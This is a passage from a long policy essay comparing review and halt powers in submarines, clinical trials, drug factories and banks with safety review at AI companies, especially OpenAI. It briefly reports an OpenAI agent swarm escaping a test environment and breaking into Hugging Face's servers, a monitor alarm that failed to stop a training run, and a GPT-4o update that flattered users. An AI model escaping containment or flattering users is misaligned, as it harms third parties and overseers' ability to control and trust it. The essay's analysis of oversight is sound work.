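An override can happen even in this system, as it did with the submarine Scorpion. The Navy wanted shorter overhauls during the Cold War, and the Chief of Naval Operations allowed Scorpion a reduced overhaul that postponed its SUBSAFE inspections. The postponement may not have caused the submarine's sinking. Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it, and Leveson thinks one of Scorpion's own torpedoes probably exploded.

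Records can also be false. For 32 years, the director of metallurgy at a foundry that supplied castings for submarine hulls faked the results of strength and toughness tests. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the fraud affected 30 submarines and about half of the foundry's castings for the Navy. There was no evidence that managers knew before 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. The Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts. Repeating a few tests elsewhere without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would probably have exposed the fraud decades earlier.

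### Committees that see what the sponsor can't

A company or public body that sponsors a clinical trial usually wants the treatment to succeed. During the trial, the sponsor and the doctors running it shouldn't know which group of patients is doing better, because knowing could change whom they enrol and how they judge symptoms. A data monitoring committee, commonly three to eight outside experts, looks at the results for each group. It is often the only committee that sees them (Bierer, 2016).

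Data monitoring committees mostly advise a trial's organisers. In *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005), Grant, Altman and colleagues found wide but not unanimous support for this advisory role, on the grounds that the organisers are responsible for the trial. They also recommended covering members' costs but keeping any other reward too small to affect a decision.

Such a committee is near the bottom of the ladder of powers, because the sponsor can ignore its advice and continue the trial. But the sponsor can't easily argue that the results look fine, because it hasn't seen them. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, for example, the steering committee learns only whether the monitors recommend continuing. A committee that advises stopping normally has to explain why, so a sponsor that continues anyway knowingly exposes patients to whatever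 the committee found.

Even if a sponsor finishes a trial against the committee's advice, it normally can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. An AI company that copied only the committee would leave out this stronger check.

### A stopping boundary with numbers

A committee that checks a trial's results repeatedly is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one. If it applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at five equally spaced points, it will get at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. Statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence early in a trial, when there are few results.

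One common method is the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. For seven equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the committee considers stopping at look *k* if the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, exceeds

2.063 × √(7/*k*)

The Beta-blocker Heart Attack Trial, for example, compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people who had had a heart attack. The monitoring board reviewed deaths about every six months, and its seventh and final review would have been in June 1982. The table combines the trial's results, from Grant and colleagues, with boundaries calculated from the formula.

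| Look | Date | Difference in deaths, in standard errors | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 1979 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| 2 | October 1979 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| 3 | March 1980 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| 4 | October 1980 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| 5 | April 1981 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| 6 | October 1981 | 2.82 | 2.23 |

In October 1979 the results passed 1.96, the limit for somebody who looks only once. They didn't pass the stricter boundary until October 1981, when 183 people had died on the placebo and 135 on propranolol. The board recommended stopping, and the trial ended nine months early.

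An AIDS trial shows why reviewers wait for strong evidence before stopping a trial early. By August 1991, 39 patients on a drug called ddC had got worse or died, compared with 19 on ddI. The probability of so large a difference by chance was 0.009, but the guideline for stopping at that stage required 0.001, so the committee let the trial continue. By September 1992, the totals were 152 on ddC and 157 on ddI, and the trial had found no clear difference between the drugs.

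Some trials use a simpler rule. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, the monitors work on the principle that stopping early may need a difference of at least three standard errors, whenever they check the results. Many committees also accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because patients are taking the risk. A large trial of hormone therapy stopped in 2002 after the breast cancer results crossed their boundary for stopping, although the increases in heart disease and stroke had not crossed theirs. The organisers had already told participants about the heart and stroke risks in 2000 and 2001, so the committee had options other than ending the trial.

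These committees use boundaries as guidance and can depart from them. In a trial of mattresses to prevent pressure sores, the first results crossed the boundary after 181 patients, but the committee recommended continuing because it wanted a trial large enough to be convincing. At the next analysis, the results were back inside the boundary. They later crossed it again, and the trial stopped after 446 patients.

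AI testers face the same problem with repeated looks. Suppose the invented company's assistant still pays the wrong person in 4 of every 1,000 attacks, and the engineers keep adding filters that do nothing. A batch of 500 attacks will produce no wrong payments about 13% of the time. If the engineers can ask for five re-tests and keep the best result, the chance of at least one such batch rises to 52%. A rule set in January would need to limit the number of re-tests, or pool their results until somebody showed that the assistant had really changed.

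### How often sponsors follow the advice

There seems to be no good figure for how often clinical trial sponsors follow the advice of data monitoring committees. Clemens, Elbourne and colleagues (2005), in *Data monitoring in randomized controlled trials*, surveyed trial investigators and organisations and found that committees' roles varied widely, with little documented evidence of what they did. In one survey of 31 recent trials, only four had a committee. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, examined the written terms of 13 committees. These broadly met the recommended standards, but they don't show whether sponsors followed the committees' advice.

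Some clinical trials require a report when the monitors' advice is overruled. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a bowel-cancer trial with a rule that ends it after 80 patients if fewer than half of those on the new treatment complete the planned surgery. The steering committee makes the final decision on whether to continue, but must notify the ethics committee if it doesn't follow the monitors' advice. If every sponsor had to do this, it would at least be possible to count how often monitors are overruled.

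A monitoring board can also put pressure on a sponsor by raising concerns outside the company. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board told the company and US health officials that the figure might be based on outdated information, and the officials made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca soon issued an updated figure of 76%. The board could not block the announcement, but it had the trial data and could contact people outside the company.

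### Quality units in drug factories

US law gives a drug factory's reviewers much more direct power. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves specifications, such as how much active ingredient a tablet must contain.

Ingredients wait in quarantine until the quality unit releases them. Production staff then make the batch and record each step. A laboratory tests samples against the specification, and the quality unit reviews the results and the production record. If a result is out of range or the record is inconsistent, the company has to investigate before anyone can release the batch. A factory manager with a late shipment has no legal authority to send it out without the unit's approval. In the European Union, a named "qualified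 person" is personally responsible for certifying each batch.

The quality unit is part of the company, so it ultimately answers to executives who want to sell the drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies outside pressure through inspections, warning letters and court action. For years, its inspectors have cited quality units for lacking proper written procedures or not following them, and this is among the most common problems they cite. Inspectors don't choose factories at random, so these citations don't give the failure rate for the whole industry.

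The quality unit at Ranbaxy, a generic drug maker, had the formal right to reject drugs, but this did not prevent fraud. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty to federal charges over adulterated drugs and false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. It had misreported the dates of tests of how well its drugs kept over time. A former employee had alerted the authorities.

A factory can also get around a hold by hiding it. In 2021, cross-contamination at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore ruined a batch of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. Congressional investigators later reported that staff had removed quality-assurance "hold" tags from containers before an FDA visit. Johnson & Johnson, the buyer, whose name was on the vaccine, found the contamination through separate tests in its own laboratory, and the batch didn't reach patients.

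### Bank models

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a portfolio could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check these models. The agencies said that the people who validate a model should not have built it, plan to use it, or have a stake in whether it passes.

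SR 11-7's guiding principle was "effective challenge", which depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Even an excellent validator would not meet that standard if managers ignored their findings. Control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also let a bank use a model temporarily before full validation, subject to deadlines and limits. These powers allow reviewers to stop some uses of a model without stopping all of them. For example, a bank might keep using a model for small loans while validators work out why it fails on large ones.

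In 2012, model reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a flawed risk model. The bank's Chief Investment Office had a trading portfolio close to its risk limits, and the new model cut the measured risk roughly in half. An internal inquiry later found that the model depended on staff copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets and contained a calculation error, and that the reviewers may have rushed because of pressure from the business. The portfolio lost about $6 billion. In 2013 regulators fined the bank $920 million for failures that went well beyond the model.

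The reviewers at JPMorgan belonged to a separate group and could have withheld approval. Like the aviation regulators after the first 737 MAX crash, they were slow to use their power.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies involved, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG explains that regulators can still criticise a bank when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. SR 11-7 was also guidance, not law, but examiners used it to demand changes. The change therefore weakens the validators' position when a business head asks what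 happens if the bank ignores them.

The new guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, although it covers simpler AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. This debate is mostly about the excluded systems. If a large bank bought the hypothetical email assistant, the guidance would cover the bank's loan-scoring model but not the assistant that pays its invoices. The agencies plan to ask for information about the excluded systems.

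### Why workers don't stop the job

Many companies in dangerous industries give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe. Rules introduced after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people, have required offshore oil operators in the United States to do this. It sounds like the strongest safeguard, since anyone can use it without waiting for a committee to meet.

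But workers can find it hard to use stop-work authority even when everyone has it. Consultants interviewed workers on the Deepwater Horizon weeks before the explosion, and only about half felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012, staff discovered a leaking pipe and tried to find the source of the leak. Chevron's employees had stop-work authority, but the unit kept running until the pipe ruptured. A vapour cloud engulfed nineteen workers, who escaped, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the stop-work policy had not worked as intended.

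When a worker stops a job, the lost production and colleagues' annoyance are immediate, but nobody can see the accident that didn't happen. The danger is often unclear too, and people tend to assume that a more senior person beside them would have spoken up. This is the social shirking that Sagan described.

Toyota makes it easier for workers to stop the assembly line. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. Pulling the cord is treated as an ordinary request for help, not an accusation, even when a worker does it several times in a shift. An AI company could let any engineer pause a release for a day without first proving that it's dangerous. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to win an argument to stop it, and a day's pause would have been a much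 smaller request.

### Conditions for an effective halt

These cases suggest six conditions. Because they come from comparing a few industries rather than varying one condition at a time, it isn't possible to say which matters most. Drug factories can meet nearly all six on paper and still ship bad drugs.

| Condition | What it would mean for the invented assistant | How well it transfers to AI |
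|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Reviewers have test records and a set of attacks that the engineers never see | Well inside a company, less well for outsiders |
| A trigger set in advance | The January rule fixes the number of attacks and limits re-tests | Poorly where nobody agrees how to measure the danger |
| No release without approval | The assistant can't make payments until a reviewer signs | Well for public launches; internal use needs its own gate |
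| A recorded override | The chief executive signs the reasons, and the board sees them before launch | Well, and at little cost |
| Protection from reprisal | The product owner has no say over reviewers' pay, promotion or redundancy | Fairly well, though reviewers may want jobs at the same few companies later |
| The means to withdraw | The company can switch off payments without shutting down email | Well on its own servers, not at all for published weights |

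An AI company can test its own model whenever it likes, so reviewers can't restrict its access to results quite as a clinical trial does. The nearest substitute is for reviewers to test the model with secret attacks, since engineers can't tune a filter to attacks they haven't seen. Each set of attacks loses some of its value once the engineers learn which ones succeeded, so reviewers need the time and staff to keep writing new ones.

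Stopping criteria set in advance are harder to apply to AI. A steel casting has to reach a known strength, and a tablet has to contain a stated dose. Developers have no comparable numerical limit on how much a model may help a novice make a biological weapon, and people who agree on the test results may still disagree about what they mean. Unlike the water pressure on a submarine, attackers also keep looking for new ways around a model's filters, so a pass would need an expiry date.

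A clear numerical rule can still be a bad one. If the company requires 3,000 attacks without a single success, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the board's limit, would still fail the test about 26% of the time. The board could allow a few successful attacks in a longer test, but it would have to choose the numbers before anyone saw the results. Otherwise the product owner would have a good statistical argument for whichever version of the test the assistant happened to pass.

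Withdrawal can be partial. After Thresher sank, the Navy kept its other submarines at sea but immediately limited how deep they could dive. An AI company can similarly limit a model on its own servers by removing a risky tool or restricting who may use it. A partial halt is less disruptive, so a reviewer is more likely to order one and an executive is less likely to fight it. The company has to build the controls before launch so that in an emergency it can, for example, turn off payments without also turning off email.

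The power to pause deployment doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights. A drug company can trace a bad batch by its number and ask pharmacies to return unsold stock, but a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A developer that intends to publish weights could first run the model only on its own servers for several months, during which reviewers could still withdraw it.

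## What people who do the reviewing report

A submarine certifier or a drug factory's quality unit can hold up work because a rule requires everyone else to wait, but people who review AI inside technology companies mostly report having to persuade their colleagues to wait. The main interview studies date from 2019 to 2023, before most developers had published safety frameworks, so they are best read as accounts of that period. The accounts from 2026 come mainly from people who had just left OpenAI, some of them involuntarily.

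### Influence without authority

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley whom they called "ethics owners". In company jargon, the owner of a project is responsible for it across several departments but doesn't necessarily command any of them. Metcalf and colleagues found that the job had to fit beliefs already common in the industry: that talented engineers can work out what is right for themselves, that a technical tool can fix most problems, and that ethics has to be compatible with what the market rewards. An ethics owner who accepted these beliefs could easily end up writing checklists that engineers could complete without changing their plans.

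For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) held semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. They found that companies mostly acted after something had gone wrong or outsiders had complained, and that people often did responsible-AI work on top of their official duties. The researchers also held a workshop on what would have to change, and one of the main topics was the ability to veto an AI system.

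*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to the situation of a reviewer facing a product owner. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people about getting ethics into product development. Companies had published principles, but their teams' work often had little connection with them. The ethics staff had few formal powers, so they relied on persuasion, personal relationships and sometimes charisma. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to build support almost from nothing.

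In the invented company, a reviewer in this position who wanted another 2,500 attacks on the email assistant would have to persuade the product owner, and being on good terms might help. A reviewer who controls a release gate can get the attacks run even if they are unpopular.

Relationships can help reviewers stay informed, though. Ali and colleagues found that companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the contacts who told them what was going on. A reviewer with the power to pause deployment would have the same problem if nobody confided in them.

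These interviews are limited as evidence about frontier AI. Many of the people interviewed worked on fairness or privacy, where a company can dispute what counts as a failure more easily than it can dispute a payment to the wrong person. The researchers also didn't compare staff who had a veto with similar staff who lacked one, so the finding that people without authority found the job hard doesn't prove that authority would have led to better decisions.

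### What experts thought labs should do

Surveys of specialists can also show what reviewers need. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 people they considered leading experts from AI labs, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what labs trying to build artificial general intelligence should do.

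Almost all respondents (98%) somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. Majorities supported all but one of the 50 statements, including that labs should have an internal audit team, pause development when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and require at least two people to make critical decisions.

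The most popular statements would have kept majority support even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed with them. For example, a statement that 50 of the 51 respondents agreed with would still have had the support of 54% of the 92 people invited. How Schuett and colleagues chose those 92 matters more. They didn't draw them at random from everyone with relevant knowledge, and people who specialise in AI safety and governance are likely to think that labs need more of both.

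Respondents from the labs agreed with the statements slightly more, on average, than those from academia and civil society. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as outsiders' wishes, but agreeing that a lab should pause is easy when the survey doesn't mention a launch date or a competitor. The survey measured opinion about what labs should do and didn't test whether any of it works. Respondents could all favour internal audit without knowing about the experiments in which auditors softened their fraud ratings when they reported to the board's committee.

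### Working against the launch date

Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and both ethical problems and the harms that staff prevent are hard to express as numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts much the same for work that an employer can't measure.

The complaint has come up repeatedly at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who resigned as its head of alignment in May 2024, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. Kalinowski wrote on social media that surveillance and autonomous weapons deserved "more deliberation than they got", and that the objection was mainly to the process, not to particular executives (Michigan Public, 2026).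 OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski wasn't a safety reviewer, but made a similar complaint about haste.

The most detailed account from 2026 is by David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 advanced model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. He announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in early October, after three and a half years at the company.

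Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. He accepted that the company had thrived this way, but wrote that the method "guarantees periodic failures", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as praising his former colleagues but finding too little care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

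Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with several layers of safeguards and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of his essay, adds that he had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. It also describes a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

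The alarm did not pause the run automatically. If it had, the people in charge would have had to decide whether to restart the run, and each false alarm would have wasted some computing time.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants has limits. NASA had decades of experience with dangerous machines and still lost two shuttles, so hiring people from such industries won't be enough if the launch schedule stays the same. Reactor engineers also understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how frontier models fail. Robinson seems to recognise this. In the Chinese account, he also wants companies to wait to build much stronger models until researchers learn how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching. That would amount to a halt in training, and someone would have to judge when the science was good enough to end it.

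### How reliable a witness Robinson is

Constantin reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the essay by listing improvements the company was making, including tighter security in its research and testing systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. OpenAI also said it was making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. If it keeps that promise, it will sometimes have to slow down, but it didn't say in its reply who would decide that a model had become too capable.

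The journalist Josh Marshall gave a more personal assessment in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, published in Talking Points Memo on 8 October. Marshall is sceptical both of AI's boosters and of people who expect it to destroy humanity, and wanted to hear from someone in neither camp. Robinson seemed to fit, since he came from policy research and joined OpenAI in 2023 with views close to Marshall's. But three years at the company left Robinson unable to rule out a catastrophe.

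Marshall had two reservations. Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, although a Japan Today headline calls him an engineer. His team explained the models and their risks to outsiders, so he saw many launches up close but learned most of the technical results from others. Marshall also thought anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs some of its assumptions, and heard this in how Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior".

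The second reservation is unusual, because people more often suspect a former employee of a grudge, though both could be true of the same person. Marshall still found the call for regulation reasonable, since AI companies need stricter rules whether the danger comes from the technology or from careless teams.

Robinson's evidence is strongest on pace, which he could see for himself, and weaker on whether OpenAI launched any particular model with inadequate safeguards. The reporting line was not his main complaint. He had helped write the rules that give the chief executive the final decision, and according to the Chinese account, he concluded that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company.

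### What objecting costs

Reviewers also have to consider what happens to them after they object. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 who worked with software, across five continents, about their ethical concerns. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and advertising. People often knew what was wrong but couldn't risk pressing the point, for example because they depended on the job for their income. Even engineers with scarce skills often lacked the power to get a problem fixed.

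Two of those concerns led to resignations at OpenAI in 2026. Kalinowski resigned over military use, and Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left in February over plans for adverts in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label adverts and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig feared that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew (2026). The same incentives could weaken a rule about safety testing, though Hitzig was predicting the effects of advertising and not reporting a broken rule.

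A team can also discourage objections without threatening anyone. For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and other researchers asked three company teams and one group of activists to play a game designed to start arguments about AI ethics, then asked how these discussions compared with the teams' usual ones. People held back when others in the room had power over them, and when a concern seemed to be outside the scope of the meeting. The game was unlikely to change a product, but it could help people find colleagues who shared their worries. At the email assistant's launch meeting, a reviewer might likewise not mention the conference date because the meeting seemed to be about the number of attacks.

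Ali and colleagues thought the personal risk of raising ethical issues was especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often than others did, and also felt more able to act on them. Both can be true if the people who speak up most also face the most risk. Practitioners as a whole still lacked the support they needed, which matches the older interviews. But the survey covered the software industry generally, where few people review anything as powerful as a frontier model.

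### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what a reviewer may tell an outside evaluator. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) records that the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, with a statement from OpenAI. Some accounts date them to 9 October, but that was the day OpenAI defended the decision in a public post, after the three had sent its safety oversight groups a letter and published it. Robinson resigned between these dates, and the reports don't connect the resignation to the dismissals.

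In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
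|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, which was a breach of trust | Balesni believes they put safety before the company's near-term interests |
| Contact with METR | It gave no details | OpenAI told Korbak the problem was how he communicated with METR; he replied that talking to METR was his job |
| Handling of material | They mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures | Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material |
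| Effect on other staff | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Communications about the dismissals may have chilled open disagreement |

Both accounts could be partly right. Talking to METR may well have been Korbak's job, but he could still have broken a rule about what to send or how to send it. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's servers has good reason to control information about its weaknesses, since attackers could use it. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to read the policy and the messages, and find out whether a manager had approved the contact. OpenAI published none of this information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) was still describing the same two positions on 23 October.

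There is also no public evidence that the three had tried to stop a particular launch. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and Korbak dealt with an incident that had already happened. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI punishes people who vote against a release.

Korbak's firing could still affect reviewers who had nothing to do with it. Someone who doesn't know which message got him fired can't tell which of their own messages are safe, so a cautious person would tell METR less. This would happen even if OpenAI was entirely right about the policy. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

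California's SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on it. METR is none of these, so an employee who talks to it seems to depend on the company's own policy for protection. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing that policy and letting the board's safety committee review any dismissal of a safety researcher. Under professional standards for internal auditors, a board should approve the removal of a company's chief audit executive, but this doesn't protect more junior reviewers.

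### Who speaks and who stays silent

All these accounts come from people who chose to talk. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 reviewers are unhappy, and half of them agree to an interview, along with 5% of the satisfied reviewers. The researcher will interview ten unhappy reviewers and four satisfied ones, so about 71% of the interviews will be critical even though 80% of the reviewers are satisfied.

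Fear has the opposite effect. If only two of the 20 unhappy reviewers dare to speak, they will make up a third of those interviewed, and after a few well-publicised dismissals none may speak. An outsider can't tell which of these biases is larger. People who have left are freer to talk, so the public record contains more from those who gave up than from those who stayed and got something changed.

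Departures are weak evidence by themselves, because people leave AI companies for many reasons. Gizmodo listed many safety leaders who had left OpenAI since 2024, including Miles Brundage, who went on to lead the proposal for outside audits. Half of xAI's founders had also left by February 2026, and Tech Brew described the two latest farewells as amicable.

Confidentiality hides successes as well as failures. A reviewer who persuaded a team to fix a dangerous flaw usually can't describe the flaw, and the company may prefer not to mention it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their vested shares at stake. It then dropped the practice, so public criticism may have increased even if conditions inside didn't get worse.

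A satisfied reviewer might say that the developers fixed most problems weeks before the launch meeting, and that they would have been more guarded if reviewers had held a veto. In the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved a planned launch of its Astra model because it had failed the company's safety tests. The people who ran those tests might describe working at OpenAI quite differently than he does.

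Even with these gaps, the complaint about launch deadlines is fairly credible. It comes from anonymous staff at several companies and from named people who left OpenAI, and they held different jobs and objected to different things. The accounts also agree that the person who objects bears most of the consequences. The known consequences range from an awkward meeting to losing a job, though OpenAI denies that the dismissals were for raising objections. On reporting lines, the accounts agree only that reviewers without formal authority depend on other people's goodwill. None of the researchers compared reviewers who answered to a product owner with reviewers who answered to someone else.

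A company could collect better evidence by surveying all its reviewers, as Boeing did with the employees who represented the aviation regulator. It could ask whether they had wanted to delay a launch in the past year, whom they told, what happened to the launch and how their next appraisal went. On a team of, say, twelve, a manager could probably guess who had written what, so an outside body would have to hold the answers and publish only the totals.

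## AI releases that went ahead and AI releases that were stopped

Outsiders rarely learn what a reviewer thought of a launch unless it went badly or the company announced that it had held something back. Each of these cases became public in one of those two ways, and most come from OpenAI, so they aren't a fair sample of how AI companies decide what to release.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful new OpenAI models before users saw them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. The test used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release publicly until March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval.

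The reviewers had no findings because nobody had asked them to review the Bing chatbot. The decision seems to have been Microsoft's alone. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board heard about the test only through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 and within days had to limit conversation length because the chatbot was producing threats and insults in long conversations.

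OpenAI's own directors didn't know about the test either. According to an extract from Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, published in The Wall Street Journal in 2025, one director heard about it from an employee in a corridor, just after leaving a six-hour board meeting at which the executives hadn't mentioned it.

Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. It is still unclear whether somebody ignored the safety board or thought that a small trial didn't count as a release. In either case, Microsoft's engineers could switch the model on without the board's signature, so the board could stop a release only if they asked for its approval first.

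### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, it ran automated tests, had expert testers try the new version, and ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI could block a launch over poor results on serious safety tests, but it didn't test for excessive flattery or treat it as a reason to block one.

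According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the update scored well on automated tests and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong call, but didn't name the person who made the decision.

OpenAI released the update to users on 24 and 25 April. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good.

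There is still disagreement about why OpenAI let the A/B test results decide the launch. OpenAI presented the launch as a misjudgement. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the new version had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT, which gave the company a commercial reason to trust the test. Both explanations could be true, because the same figures showed that people liked the update and that it was good for business.

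Like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers couldn't quantify their concern. They could only advise, and their advice rested on a feeling that conflicted with a measurement. The damage was limited because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could restore the previous one.

### Meta's automated reviews and chatbot standards

For years, reviewers at Meta had assessed the risks of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them.

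Under the new process, a feature no longer had to wait for a reviewer's approval and could launch unless something in the team's answers sent it to a person. Meta told NPR that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complicated ones. But the documents showed the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Outsiders can't tell whether only low-risk decisions were automated without knowing which features went to human reviewers.

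Automation could help if it handled hundreds of trivial changes and left reviewers more time for the few that mattered. The questionnaire is the weak point, because teams can't report risks they haven't noticed, and teams with a launch date have little reason to look for them.

Meta also failed that year at setting policy. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. The document allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

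An independent reviewer would not have fixed this by testing the chatbots against the standards, because chatbots that behaved this way would have passed. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, which is hard to reconcile with the approvals. Perhaps each department assumed that another had read the examples carefully, or perhaps they all read them and accepted them. Nobody outside Meta can tell which, but the first would be the social shirking that Sagan described.

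### OpenAI's halts in July and August 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work at different times. Its two-week pause in training followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. News reports often wrongly describe a single pause that August, caused by a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | One workload at a time, as each met new security controls |
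| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating | As each workload met the rules; many were still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked | 28 August |

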